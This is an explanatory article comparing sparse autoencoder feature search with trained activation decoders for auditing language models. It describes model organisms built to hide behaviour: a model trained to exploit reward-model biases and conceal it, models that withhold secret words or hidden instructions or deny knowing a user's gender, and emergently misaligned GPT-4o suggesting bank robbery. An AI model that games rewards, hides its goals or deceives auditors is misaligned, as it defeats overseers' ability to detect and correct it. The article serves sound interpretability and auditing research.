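# Activation Decoders and Sparse Autoencoder Features as Tools for Open-Ended Discovery in Language Models

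## Open-ended discovery and the two ways of reading an activation

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Between prompt and reply, the network computes many intermediate values, and some of the information in them never reaches the reply. People who audit a model before its release have two main kinds of tool for finding out what that information is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits the intermediate values into components, and an auditor can try to identify each component from the texts in which it is strongest. An activation decoder is a second language model that takes the same values as input and writes about them in ordinary language.

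Auditors can use either tool to check a suspicion they already have. Open-ended discovery, looking for what a model represents without naming the concept beforehand, is harder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. An auditor could list possible causes, such as a Russian name in the prompt, a hidden instruction or a fault in the training data, and test them one by one, but the real cause might not be on the list.

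### What an activation is

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so after layer 30 the list holds the token's starting values plus the outputs of thirty layers. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with introducing the idea. *Talking Heads*, which examines two language models, describes how earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

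An activation is this list of numbers at one layer for one token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each list, so a prompt of a thousand tokens yields 96,000 activations and more than a billion numbers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a late token can carry information about everything before it. The last token before the Russian reply would therefore be a sensible place to start.

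Activations are hard to read partly because they contain so many numbers, but also because a single number in the residual stream need not mean anything on its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One can apply any reversible linear transformation to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, and undo it in the weights that come next. This can change every number without changing what the model computes. The paper puts the residual stream in the same class. Other parts of the network apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, so the individual numbers there (the neurons) are more likely to be meaningful. Even so, one neuron in a language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

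### Concepts as directions

Concepts often seem to correspond to directions instead, meaning fixed proportions among all the numbers in an activation. A standard example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". On this view, an activation is the sum of its concepts' directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. Elhage and colleagues think both experiment and theory support this view, though they grant that it is not a trivial claim. There are exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

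A model can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A model with 12,288 dimensions has room for only 12,288 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, since one active concept looks like slight activity in many others. This is manageable if only a few concepts are present at a time, and most concepts are absent from most texts.

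Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks represented only the two most important. When the features were absent 80 percent of the time, the networks represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

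Superposition also affects which tools can recover the concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once, whereas methods that exploit sparsity can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number. These results are about theoretical models whose features are specified in advance. Nobody has a list of a trained network's features, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations or the weights.

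### Testing for a named concept, finding an unnamed one

To detect a concept they can already name, researchers usually build a probe. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups. A probe for "the user is a native speaker of Russian" can work very well, but it detects only that concept, and researchers have to think of the concept before they can build the probe.

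Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish known from unknown concepts by whether the concept is an input to the task or its output. A researcher who asks "does this text mention dogs?" already has the concept, whereas one who asks "what predicts engagement with news headlines?" has to find it. An unknown concept can still be a familiar one, since someone may understand surprise well without knowing that it makes people click.

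Peng and colleagues use the distinction to explain why SAEs have done poorly in some tests. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and a classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built on the raw activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was in the text. Peng and colleagues attribute these results to the fact that an SAE only approximates the activation and loses some information, so a classifier with access to the original has more information to use. But the winning methods all need someone to supply the concept, and none of them can produce a list of candidate concepts.

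Reliability also matters differently in the two tasks. A feature that fails to activate on half of the relevant texts is a poor detector. It may still be a good lead, meaning a hypothesis worth testing, because once the auditor has put the concept into words, they can check it against the data without the feature. This argument seems logically sound to me, but it was made to fit results that were already known.

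 Peng and colleagues did not run an experiment that varies only whether the concept has a name.

### One activation, two paths

An SAE rewrites the activation at the last token before the Russian reply as a weighted sum of a few directions, typically fewer than a hundred, from a dictionary that often holds tens of thousands. Those few are the active features. They are numbered but not named, so the auditor looks for what each feature's top-activating examples, the passages on which it is strongest, have in common. One feature that Peng and colleagues reproduce is active on English passages about Byzantine art and riots in Constantinople, and on French and Spanish passages about the eastern empire, so "Byzantine Empire" is a fair label for it.

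Dictionaries contain far too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually labels them. For each feature, the model receives some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and describes the difference. Researchers can then score the label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. For the Russian reply, the auditor gets a few dozen labels and has to judge which are relevant to the choice of language.

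On the decoder path, the auditor inserts the activation into the input of a second language model, in place of a word, and surrounds it with ordinary text. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations this way. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders on a wider mixture of such tasks and named this kind of decoder an activation oracle. The paper distinguishes the target prompt, which goes to the model under study, from the oracle prompt, which contains the activation and the question. The oracle then writes its answer as a chatbot would.

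A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question from the auditor. Its verbalizer turns the activation into a few short paragraphs, and its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, training scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

An SAE does fairly simple arithmetic, and an auditor then infers the meaning from examples that anyone else can inspect. With a decoder, that inference happens inside another large network, and the auditor sees only the resulting sentences.

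### How open the question is

A pointed question, such as "Is the user male?", names the concept, so the decoder only has to output yes or no. An open question, such as "What is the model thinking about?" or "What are the main concepts in this activation?", the example used in *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), names no concept but still specifies the kind of answer. An NLA goes one step further and produces a description without any question. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on a closely related design, draws the same contrast between answering specific questions and translating an activation into language.

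How open a question is affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If the auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can produce a plausible "yes" from the wording of the question. But if "Russian" appears in an unprompted description, it cannot have come from the auditor's question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this argument for NLAs, and add that it is hard to imagine which question would have led them to the same observation. Unprompted descriptions can still be biased, however. They first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to list the features most useful for predicting the next words, and they acknowledge that this introduces biases of unknown size.

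Oracles have trouble with questions at every degree of openness. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a language model judge classed 49.4 percent of an oracle's answers to 77 queries as vague or generic. The queries were about the target model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and vague answers appeared regardless of the type of question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their own oracles' scores moved by about 10 percent in either direction when they rephrased a question, for instance from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to a version that suggested ethical concern as the reason.

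An SAE doesn't take a question either. On Anthropic's alignment blog, the developers of activation oracles concede that oracles will not answer questions "we don't know to ask", whereas SAEs can, at least in principle, reveal meaning that nobody was looking for. In practice, the auditor still chooses which active features to read about at the end, and that choice depends partly on what the auditor expects.

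### Model organisms and auditing games

Nobody knows everything that an activation in an ordinary model contains, so nobody can mark a tool's answers right or wrong. Researchers get around this with a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behavior. In an auditing game, an investigator who does not know the behavior tries to uncover it using the model and some tools. Karvonen and colleagues credit the idea to Marks and colleagues (2025) and describe such games as tests of whether a tool can reveal what ordinary prompting does not.

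A simple example is Taboo, a set of 20 models, each of which gives hints toward a secret word but never says it. The word is not in the prompt, so the tool has to recover something the model learned in training. A more elaborate organism, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took from Marks and colleagues, is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about a fictitious academic paper. The paper lists 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases (by putting chocolate in recipes, for example) and to conceal that it was doing so. The investigator here is an auditing agent, a language model that uses a set of tools and writes a report. It succeeds only if it establishes that the model knows about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the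 model behaves in a biased way.

These games give a definite score, but they are less open than a real audit. Asking "What is the secret word?" assumes that there is a secret and that it is a word. The agent investigating Haiku is told that the model is misaligned and that the misalignment has a root cause. An auditor of an ordinary model may not know whether there is anything to find. Narrow training can also leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read, which is why the Taboo models' training mix included 90 percent general chat data.

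### Where researchers disagree

Supporters of SAEs hold that the best tool for finding unknown concepts is one that lists them without being told what to look for and provides examples that others can check. Supporters of decoders reply that a fixed dictionary limits what an auditor can learn, while a decoder can express a specific thought in a sentence, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what a feature means. Balasubramanian and Feizi doubt both positions. They suggest viewing an SAE or an oracle as a "lossy database", a compressed copy of the activations and texts used to train it, and they argue that searching an uncompressed collection works as well or better. A related worry, called text inversion, is that an oracle may simply reconstruct the words near the activation and paraphrase them.

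The disagreement comes down to four points:

- Which tool more often turns up a concept that the auditor did not expect, rather than one that was already on the list of suspects.
- Whether either tool can recover information that is abstract, spread over many tokens, or stored in a form that no single direction captures.
- How often a lead turns out to be false, and what independent check can turn it into a confirmed finding. A decoder can confabulate, producing claims with no basis in the activation, and a reader can put the wrong label on a feature.
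- What one finding costs. An SAE is cheap to run but leaves someone to interpret its features, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

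## The case for searching sparse autoencoder features

The main argument for searching an SAE's dictionary is that the SAE learns it from activations alone, so it can contain concepts the auditor would not have thought of.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Call the activation x, the list of feature strengths z, and the reconstruction x̂. In slightly different letters, Peng and colleagues give the most common design as:

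z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − a) + c))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, a, from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with each feature's encoder direction (a row of the matrix E), and adds that feature's constant from c. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's decoder direction (a column of D), sums the results, and adds another offset, b.

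Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². An alternative design replaces TopK with a penalty in the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. The larger λ is, the fewer features stay active. But the penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. TopK avoids the shrinkage but uses as many features on a token that carries little information as on one that carries a lot. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead divides a fixed total of active features across a whole batch, and the resulting SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

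Neither loss rewards a feature for making sense to a person, but researchers hope that sparsity will encourage this anyway. If an SAE can use only 64 directions to rebuild an activation from a passage about Constantinople, a direction for the Byzantine Empire is more useful than one that blends unrelated topics. Peng and colleagues report that features often match single concepts. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat reconstruction quality and interpretability as separate questions.

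Dictionaries vary a lot in size. The SAE in *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing a word game, has about 65,000 features and reads layer 29 of Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was trained on 136 billion tokens of text and keeps 64 features per token, or about one in 33,000.

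### From a feature to a tested label

To search, the auditor runs a collection of texts through the model, records the activations at the SAE's layer, and passes each one through the encoder. This produces a table with a row for every token and a column for every feature, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The auditor then ranks the features and collects the texts that activate each of the top features most strongly.

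*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) labels a feature by showing GPT-4o ten texts on which the feature is strong and ten on which it is active but weak, and repeating this to get three candidate labels. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads 100 strong and 100 weak texts and marks those that contain each candidate concept. The method keeps the label whose marks best match the feature's behavior.

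The test matters because a label is a guess about what the feature does. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests on a few chosen top-activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts where the feature will be active in unseen texts. Support is stronger if the feature stays inactive on closely related passages that the label doesn't cover. For a feature labeled "Byzantine Empire", these might be passages about Ottoman Constantinople or the western Roman Empire.

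### Three ways to rank features

An auditor won't read all 65,000 feature labels, so what they find depends largely on how the features are ranked. The simplest method is to rank them by raw activation strength. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviors, the SAE tool takes the 50 most strongly activated features at every token of 50 prompts.

The strongest features are often active almost everywhere. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts these into types. Some track how far a token is from a sentence or paragraph boundary, some respond to whether a word carries meaning, and some favor tokens that begin with a particular letter. The model may well need these features, but an auditor learns little from them. *AuditBench* therefore used Claude Haiku 4.5 to discard features with low-level or syntactic labels, along with any token whose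 active features did not form a coherent group.

TF-IDF weighting, which comes from search engines, deals with the same problem. It multiplies a feature's strength by log(1/p), where p is the share of texts in which the feature is active. A feature that is active in every text has p = 1 and scores zero, however strong it is. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s. Common features such as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the unweighted ranking, and the weighting moved "Historical financial and social benchmarks circa 1960" to the top.

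*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) is also a larger test, though of matching rather than discovery. It used SAE features to match mathematical statements written in different formal languages. Without weighting by rarity, the features did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. A random dictionary with the same weighting also did worse on every task, so the weighting seems to help only when the features are learned.

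The remaining method is to rank features by how much their average strength differs between two sets of texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with replies from different language models and finds, for instance, that GPT-OSS-120B formats its answers as tables more often than a Qwen3 model does. The auditor can also compare two versions of a model on the same texts, which researchers call model diffing.

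An invented example shows how much the choice of ranking can matter. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on financial advice, and nobody has noticed that many of the training replies recommend gold. An auditor asks the model the same 200 questions about household budgets before and after the fine-tuning. Six of the features look like this:

| Feature label | Mean strength before | Mean strength after | Share of ordinary texts where active | TF-IDF score after | Difference |
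|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a sentence | 9.0 | 9.1 | 90% | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Household finances | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2% | 24.3 | +0.2 |
| Numbered lists | 4.0 | 3.8 | 10% | 8.7 | −0.2 |
| Advice addressed to "you" | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5% | 9.9 | +0.3 |
| Canadian pensions | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.01% | 22.1 | −0.1 |
| Gold as a safe investment | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1% | 11.1 | +1.5 |

Ranking the features by raw strength puts "End of a sentence" first and gold last. TF-IDF (with natural logarithms) ranks "End of a sentence" last and gold third, but it puts "Household finances" first, and the auditor already knew the questions were about that. Ranking by the difference between the two runs puts gold first by a wide margin, because whatever the runs have in common cancels out.

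The auditor didn't have to think of gold, but did need the earlier version of the model and questions that bring the behavior out. If the auditor had asked about gardening, the gold feature might have stayed inactive in both runs. Fine-tuning can also strengthen features that merely reflect the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by comparing a misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that changes due to the domain alone cancel out too.

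### Losing on known concepts, winning on unknown ones

The distinction that Peng and colleagues draw between known and unknown concepts applies to more than the classification tests in which SAEs lost to simpler methods. Researchers also supplied the concept in tests of steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, and of removing a model's knowledge of biosecurity. SAEs had negative results in both. In the steering tests, Wu and colleagues gave a model a request, such as where to go today, and a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, then scored whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Strengthening the matching SAE feature worked less well than putting the concept in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

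They consider SAEs useful for tasks in which the answer is itself a concept. Besides hypothesis generation, their main example is work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active right after the first line, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second. Experiments that intervened on the model confirmed this. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature stood for sums of roughly 40 plus 50 and another for a final digit of 5. Researchers would probably not have thought to build a probe for "roughly 40 plus 50" in advance.

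Peng and colleagues attribute these successes to a dictionary that is small enough for a computer to search completely, but whose concepts are specific enough to settle a question. If the "rabbit" feature had been active for every animal, it would have revealed little about the rhyme.

The two sides of this comparison are not equally well tested, though. SAEs lost to other methods in direct comparisons on detection and steering, but the couplet and addition examples, as Peng and colleagues describe them, don't compare SAEs with any other discovery tool. The main evidence that SAEs are *better* at discovery, and not just capable of it, is therefore the hypothesis generation study, and the same five researchers wrote both that study and the position paper.

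Some researchers who expect less of SAEs accept part of the argument. In a discussion of DeepMind's negative results, one of the researchers involved wrote that most of the good applications of SAEs were in hypothesis generation and discovery. Another was unsure whether SAEs beat the alternatives even for those uses, particularly methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor a large upfront investment. Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing game with hidden objectives, was content to treat SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. He also attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the important problems involve known concepts can accept their distinction and still not want more SAE research.

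### Hypotheses from headlines, speeches and reviews

Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict an outcome attached to a text. The outcomes were which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, the party of the person giving a speech in the US Congress, and the star rating of a Yelp restaurant review. Their SAE takes text embeddings as input, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model produces to represent a whole text. The discoveries are therefore about the texts, not about what happens inside a language model. Because each SAE has to cover only one dataset, about a thousand features are enough.

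To choose among the features, they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the strengths at once, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. They adjust the penalty until 20 features are left, then label those. GPT-4o-mini reads texts that weren't used in the search and marks where each label applies, and a second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome. This last test doesn't use the SAE, so a feature with a bad label fails even if the feature itself predicts the outcome.

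Of the SAE's 60 hypotheses for the three datasets, 45 were statistically significant after a correction for testing 20 at a time. The best of three other methods, which trains a neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label the network's units, produced 24. A method that groups texts into topics produced 23, and one that shows a language model examples and asks it for hypotheses produced 20. The SAE had more data for two of the datasets, using 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews, while cost limited two of the other methods to 20,000 texts. But the gap was widest on the headlines, where every method could use the full set, with 15 significant hypotheses from the SAE against five, three and one from the others.

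The hypotheses were also more specific than earlier findings. Headlines that referred to surprise or shock did better, and those about environmental issues or with direct questions to the reader did worse. An earlier study of Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of one party, such as "oil companies" for Democrats. The SAE produced "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", which also includes the speaker's attitude. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrases. Adding the 33 hypotheses raised the accuracy of predicting a speaker's party from 0.61 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

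Another method predicted the outcome better than the SAE only on restaurant reviews, where it explained 78% of the variation in ratings and the SAE explained 76%. It used hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restates a low rating. The SAE's hypotheses mentioned food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices.

Movva and colleagues also prove a result about how much a search can lose between feature and label. Let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts with a property and texts without it, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Write S(Z) for the gap when the property is that the feature is active, and S(Ẑ) when it is that the label applies. Then

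|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Precision here is how often the feature is active when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the feature is active. Most features and concepts are rare, so the denominator is close to 1. If a feature separates the outcome by 0.25, and its label has precision and recall of at least 0.9, the label must separate the outcome by at least about 0.15. There is no useful guarantee for a label with a recall of 0.5.

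These are all correlations, and they depend on GPT-4o-mini marking the texts correctly. A label may also predict the outcome only because both correlate with a third factor. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to handle this. The selection step works with any statistical model, so researchers can hold other factors constant when they choose features, provided they can name those factors.

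### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues ran a similar search inside a language model. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. These suggestions had no obvious connection to the training data, so the researchers looked for what had changed inside the model.

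The researchers ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their average strength had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, adding the feature's direction to the activation at every token. In a second round, they took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tuned the steering strength to keep incoherent answers to 10 percent or less, after which ten features remained.

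The most powerful feature was number 10 in the difference ranking. Its top-activating examples in ordinary text were mostly quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the houses they had shot at. In chat data it responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, and especially to those that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The next three, numbers 89, 31 and 55, were related to sarcasm. These features were often strongest on tokens with no obvious link to the concept, so a reader had to read the whole passage to recognize it.

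Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in this feature alone separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones without error. When just 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already clearly stronger, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

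Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers provide some separate support, since their written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

I think this is the best example of an SAE revealing an explanation that few people would have listed beforehand. However, the researchers already knew that the model was misaligned, had questions that showed it, and could measure it automatically. They call this a relatively easy audit, and add that after such brief and narrow fine-tuning, you would expect misalignment to be among the largest changes in the model.

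They did make the search harder in one respect by ranking the features a second time using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona and the three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor could read a hundred labels in an afternoon. But the researchers had found out which features mattered by steering the model and measuring its answers to the test questions, and they do not know how well that step would work without those questions. They also report that SAEs helped them make more progress in less time than simpler ways of finding directions in the activations, but they give no figures.

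### What a fixed dictionary offers an auditor

The wording of a question cannot influence which features an SAE contains. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs in economics, notes that with a ready-made SAE, hypothesis generation can be regarded as having already happened when the SAE was trained on outside texts. Two auditors with opposite suspicions who use the same SAE and the same texts therefore start from the same feature strengths. An activation oracle's answers, by contrast, can change when someone rephrases the question. However, a fixed dictionary can miss concepts or split one concept over several features.

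Researchers can also search the whole dictionary. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares features to tags on a text, and the encoder assigns all the tags in a single pass. Checking a text for 65,000 concepts by asking a language model about each one would take 65,000 questions.

Supporters also value that anyone can trace a label back to texts, but this only works if someone has kept the texts. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up the four features that mattered most in its own experiments on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. Three had no recorded examples, and one of these also had no label. The fourth had both, but its examples showed it responding to spaces before numbers and to the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly fit the label. This mismatch could be noticed only because there were examples to compare with the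 label.

Finally, SAE features leave little room for invented detail. Anyone with the SAE's weights can recompute a feature's strength, and the encoder, unlike a model that writes sentences, cannot add a name, a motive or a plausible detail. A feature's label can still contain invented details, though, and a wrong label misleads the auditor even when the feature's strength is computed correctly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an auditor had to work out what a model was hiding from the labels of the 50 most active features, and the usefulness of the labels depended heavily on their quality. When the secret was a single word, a list of the vocabulary items closest to the activation helped the auditor more than the labels, which were more abstract.

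### The analyst still chooses what to read

Even if the dictionary is neutral, auditors sometimes pick the features that fit an existing suspicion. For an experiment on inferring a user's gender, Balasubramanian and Feizi first instructed a language model to keep only the SAE features with strong and explicit signs of gender. The search is then no longer open-ended, because the filter specifies the concept. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* is a milder case. It takes the 200 features that increased most in each domain, and the researchers then pick among them by hand based on their labels.

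An auditor can choose which features to read without having a concept in mind. Movva and colleagues used a regression to choose 20 features and labeled them only afterwards. Wang and colleagues ranked features by difference and then by the effect of steering, and neither step required a persona in mind. An auditor can fix such a rule in advance, read every label down to a set rank, and publish the ranking so that others can read further and look for anything the auditor overlooked.

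I find this convincing about the concept, but people still choose the texts, the layer and the comparison. Wang and colleagues had good reason to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, since they knew fine-tuning had caused the problem. An auditor with one finished model and no particular complaint about it has no such obvious comparison.

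## The case for a trained decoder

An activation decoder can work from a single activation of a single finished model, with no earlier version for comparison, and its output is already in sentences. Both advantages depend on training, because a language model has to learn to read activations by training on examples for which somebody already knows the right answer or can score an attempt.

### From untrained copies to LatentQA

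Language models can do a little of this without training. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts an activation into the prompt of an ordinary language model and lets the model continue the text. But the model has only ever received word embeddings in that position, and an activation from a middle layer is a very different kind of input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA's verbalizer as a copy of the target model, it wrote nonsense. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, LatentQA addresses this mismatch by training the decoder to read activations.

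Pan and colleagues present their decoder as a more expressive kind of probe, one that returns sentences instead of a number or a single token. To train it, they needed activations paired with true statements about their content. Nobody can read such statements off an activation, so they put known information into the activations. A "control prompt" gives the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and a user's message follows. Because the researchers know the instruction, they know the right answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" A commercial language model writes the control prompt together with the questions and answers about it.

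A decoder that receives the activations of the instruction's own tokens could do this task just by recovering the words. Pan and colleagues therefore mask those activations in part of the data, so that the decoder has to answer from the activations of the user's message or the reply, which still carry traces of the instruction. The dataset has 16,732 examples. The activations come from layer 15 of the target model and enter the decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, at layer 0.

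Every example in this dataset concerns a written instruction. An auditor is more likely to care about something the model learned in training that no prompt mentions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization of the learned mapping among LatentQA's open problems, and activation oracles are an attempt to solve it.

### How an oracle receives an activation

The oracle prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. Karvonen and colleagues use a question mark as the placeholder, so with three activations from layer 18 of a model that is reading a movie review, the prompt would be:

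Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trained weights. It runs the prompt through its first two layers as usual. Then, at each placeholder, it adds the target model's activation, v, to its own residual stream, h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing v by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, v shrinks to length 10 before it is added to h. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, the difference between two activations, or the direction of an SAE feature without further adjustment.

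However, the formula ignores the magnitude of v, so the oracle receives the same input for a strong signal as for a weak one in the same direction. If an auditor subtracts one model's activation from another's, a negligible difference enters at the same strength as a large one.

Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's values instead of adding to them. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, training inflated the values at the placeholder positions to 20 times their normal length by the first layer and 100,000 times by the second. Adding a vector of matched length solved the problem. They also tried inserting the activation after the second layer instead of the first. This made no clear difference to training in two smaller models but helped in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where using the earlier position lowered scores on the auditing tests by between 1 and 11 percent.

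### A million examples of three kinds

The training data mixes three tasks:

| Task | What the oracle has to produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt questions, from the LatentQA dataset | A free answer about an instruction, such as the assistant's tone | 64,000 |
| Classification, from seven existing datasets | Yes or no, for instance on whether a statement is true or a review is negative | 336,000 |
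| Context prediction | The tokens just before or just after the stretch of text that the activations come from | 600,000 |

The context task needs no labels, so researchers can make as much training data as they like from any text. The tokens to predict never overlap with those that supplied the activations, so the oracle can't succeed by naming the token each activation came from. But it still has to reconstruct nearby text, and sceptics suspect that it produces its other answers the same way.

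Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on one, two and all three tasks. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, they compared 400,000 examples from the full mixture with 400,000 examples that left out context prediction. The more varied set did better on most measures, although it contained far fewer questions and answers, and the full mixture of a million examples did better still.

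They also tried training an oracle on SAE features. Given a feature's direction, the oracle had to answer questions about the feature's label or write out the passages that activate the feature most. It became much better at describing features, but its results on the auditing tests barely improved and sometimes got worse, so they left these tasks out of the final training mixture.

None of the oracle's million training examples uses activations from a fine-tuned model, but the oracle is then used to interpret activations from fine-tuned copies of the original model.

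### Three kinds of secret

The main tests use models that *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* introduced. Each contains a secret that it was trained not to reveal. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each model to reveal its secret, recorded its activations, and asked the oracle one question. The model's own reply does not reveal the secret.

Each Taboo model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, hints at a secret word. When asked "What is the secret word in this text?", the oracle gave the right word 21 percent of the time. The best earlier interpretability method did so 4 percent of the time. It was a variant of the logit lens, which converts an activation into a ranking of the model's vocabulary.

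The side-constraint model's secret is an extra instruction in its prompt, written in base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits. The model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, has learned to decode the instruction and follow it without mentioning it. The oracle had to repeat the instruction word for word and succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for another logit lens method.

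For the gender test, researchers fine-tuned Gemma on conversations in which every reply fits a user of one gender, and trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender with 97 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, and outperformed the best earlier method with access to the model's internals, which used SAE features. Its accuracy rose to 99.5 percent when it received only the last ten tokens.

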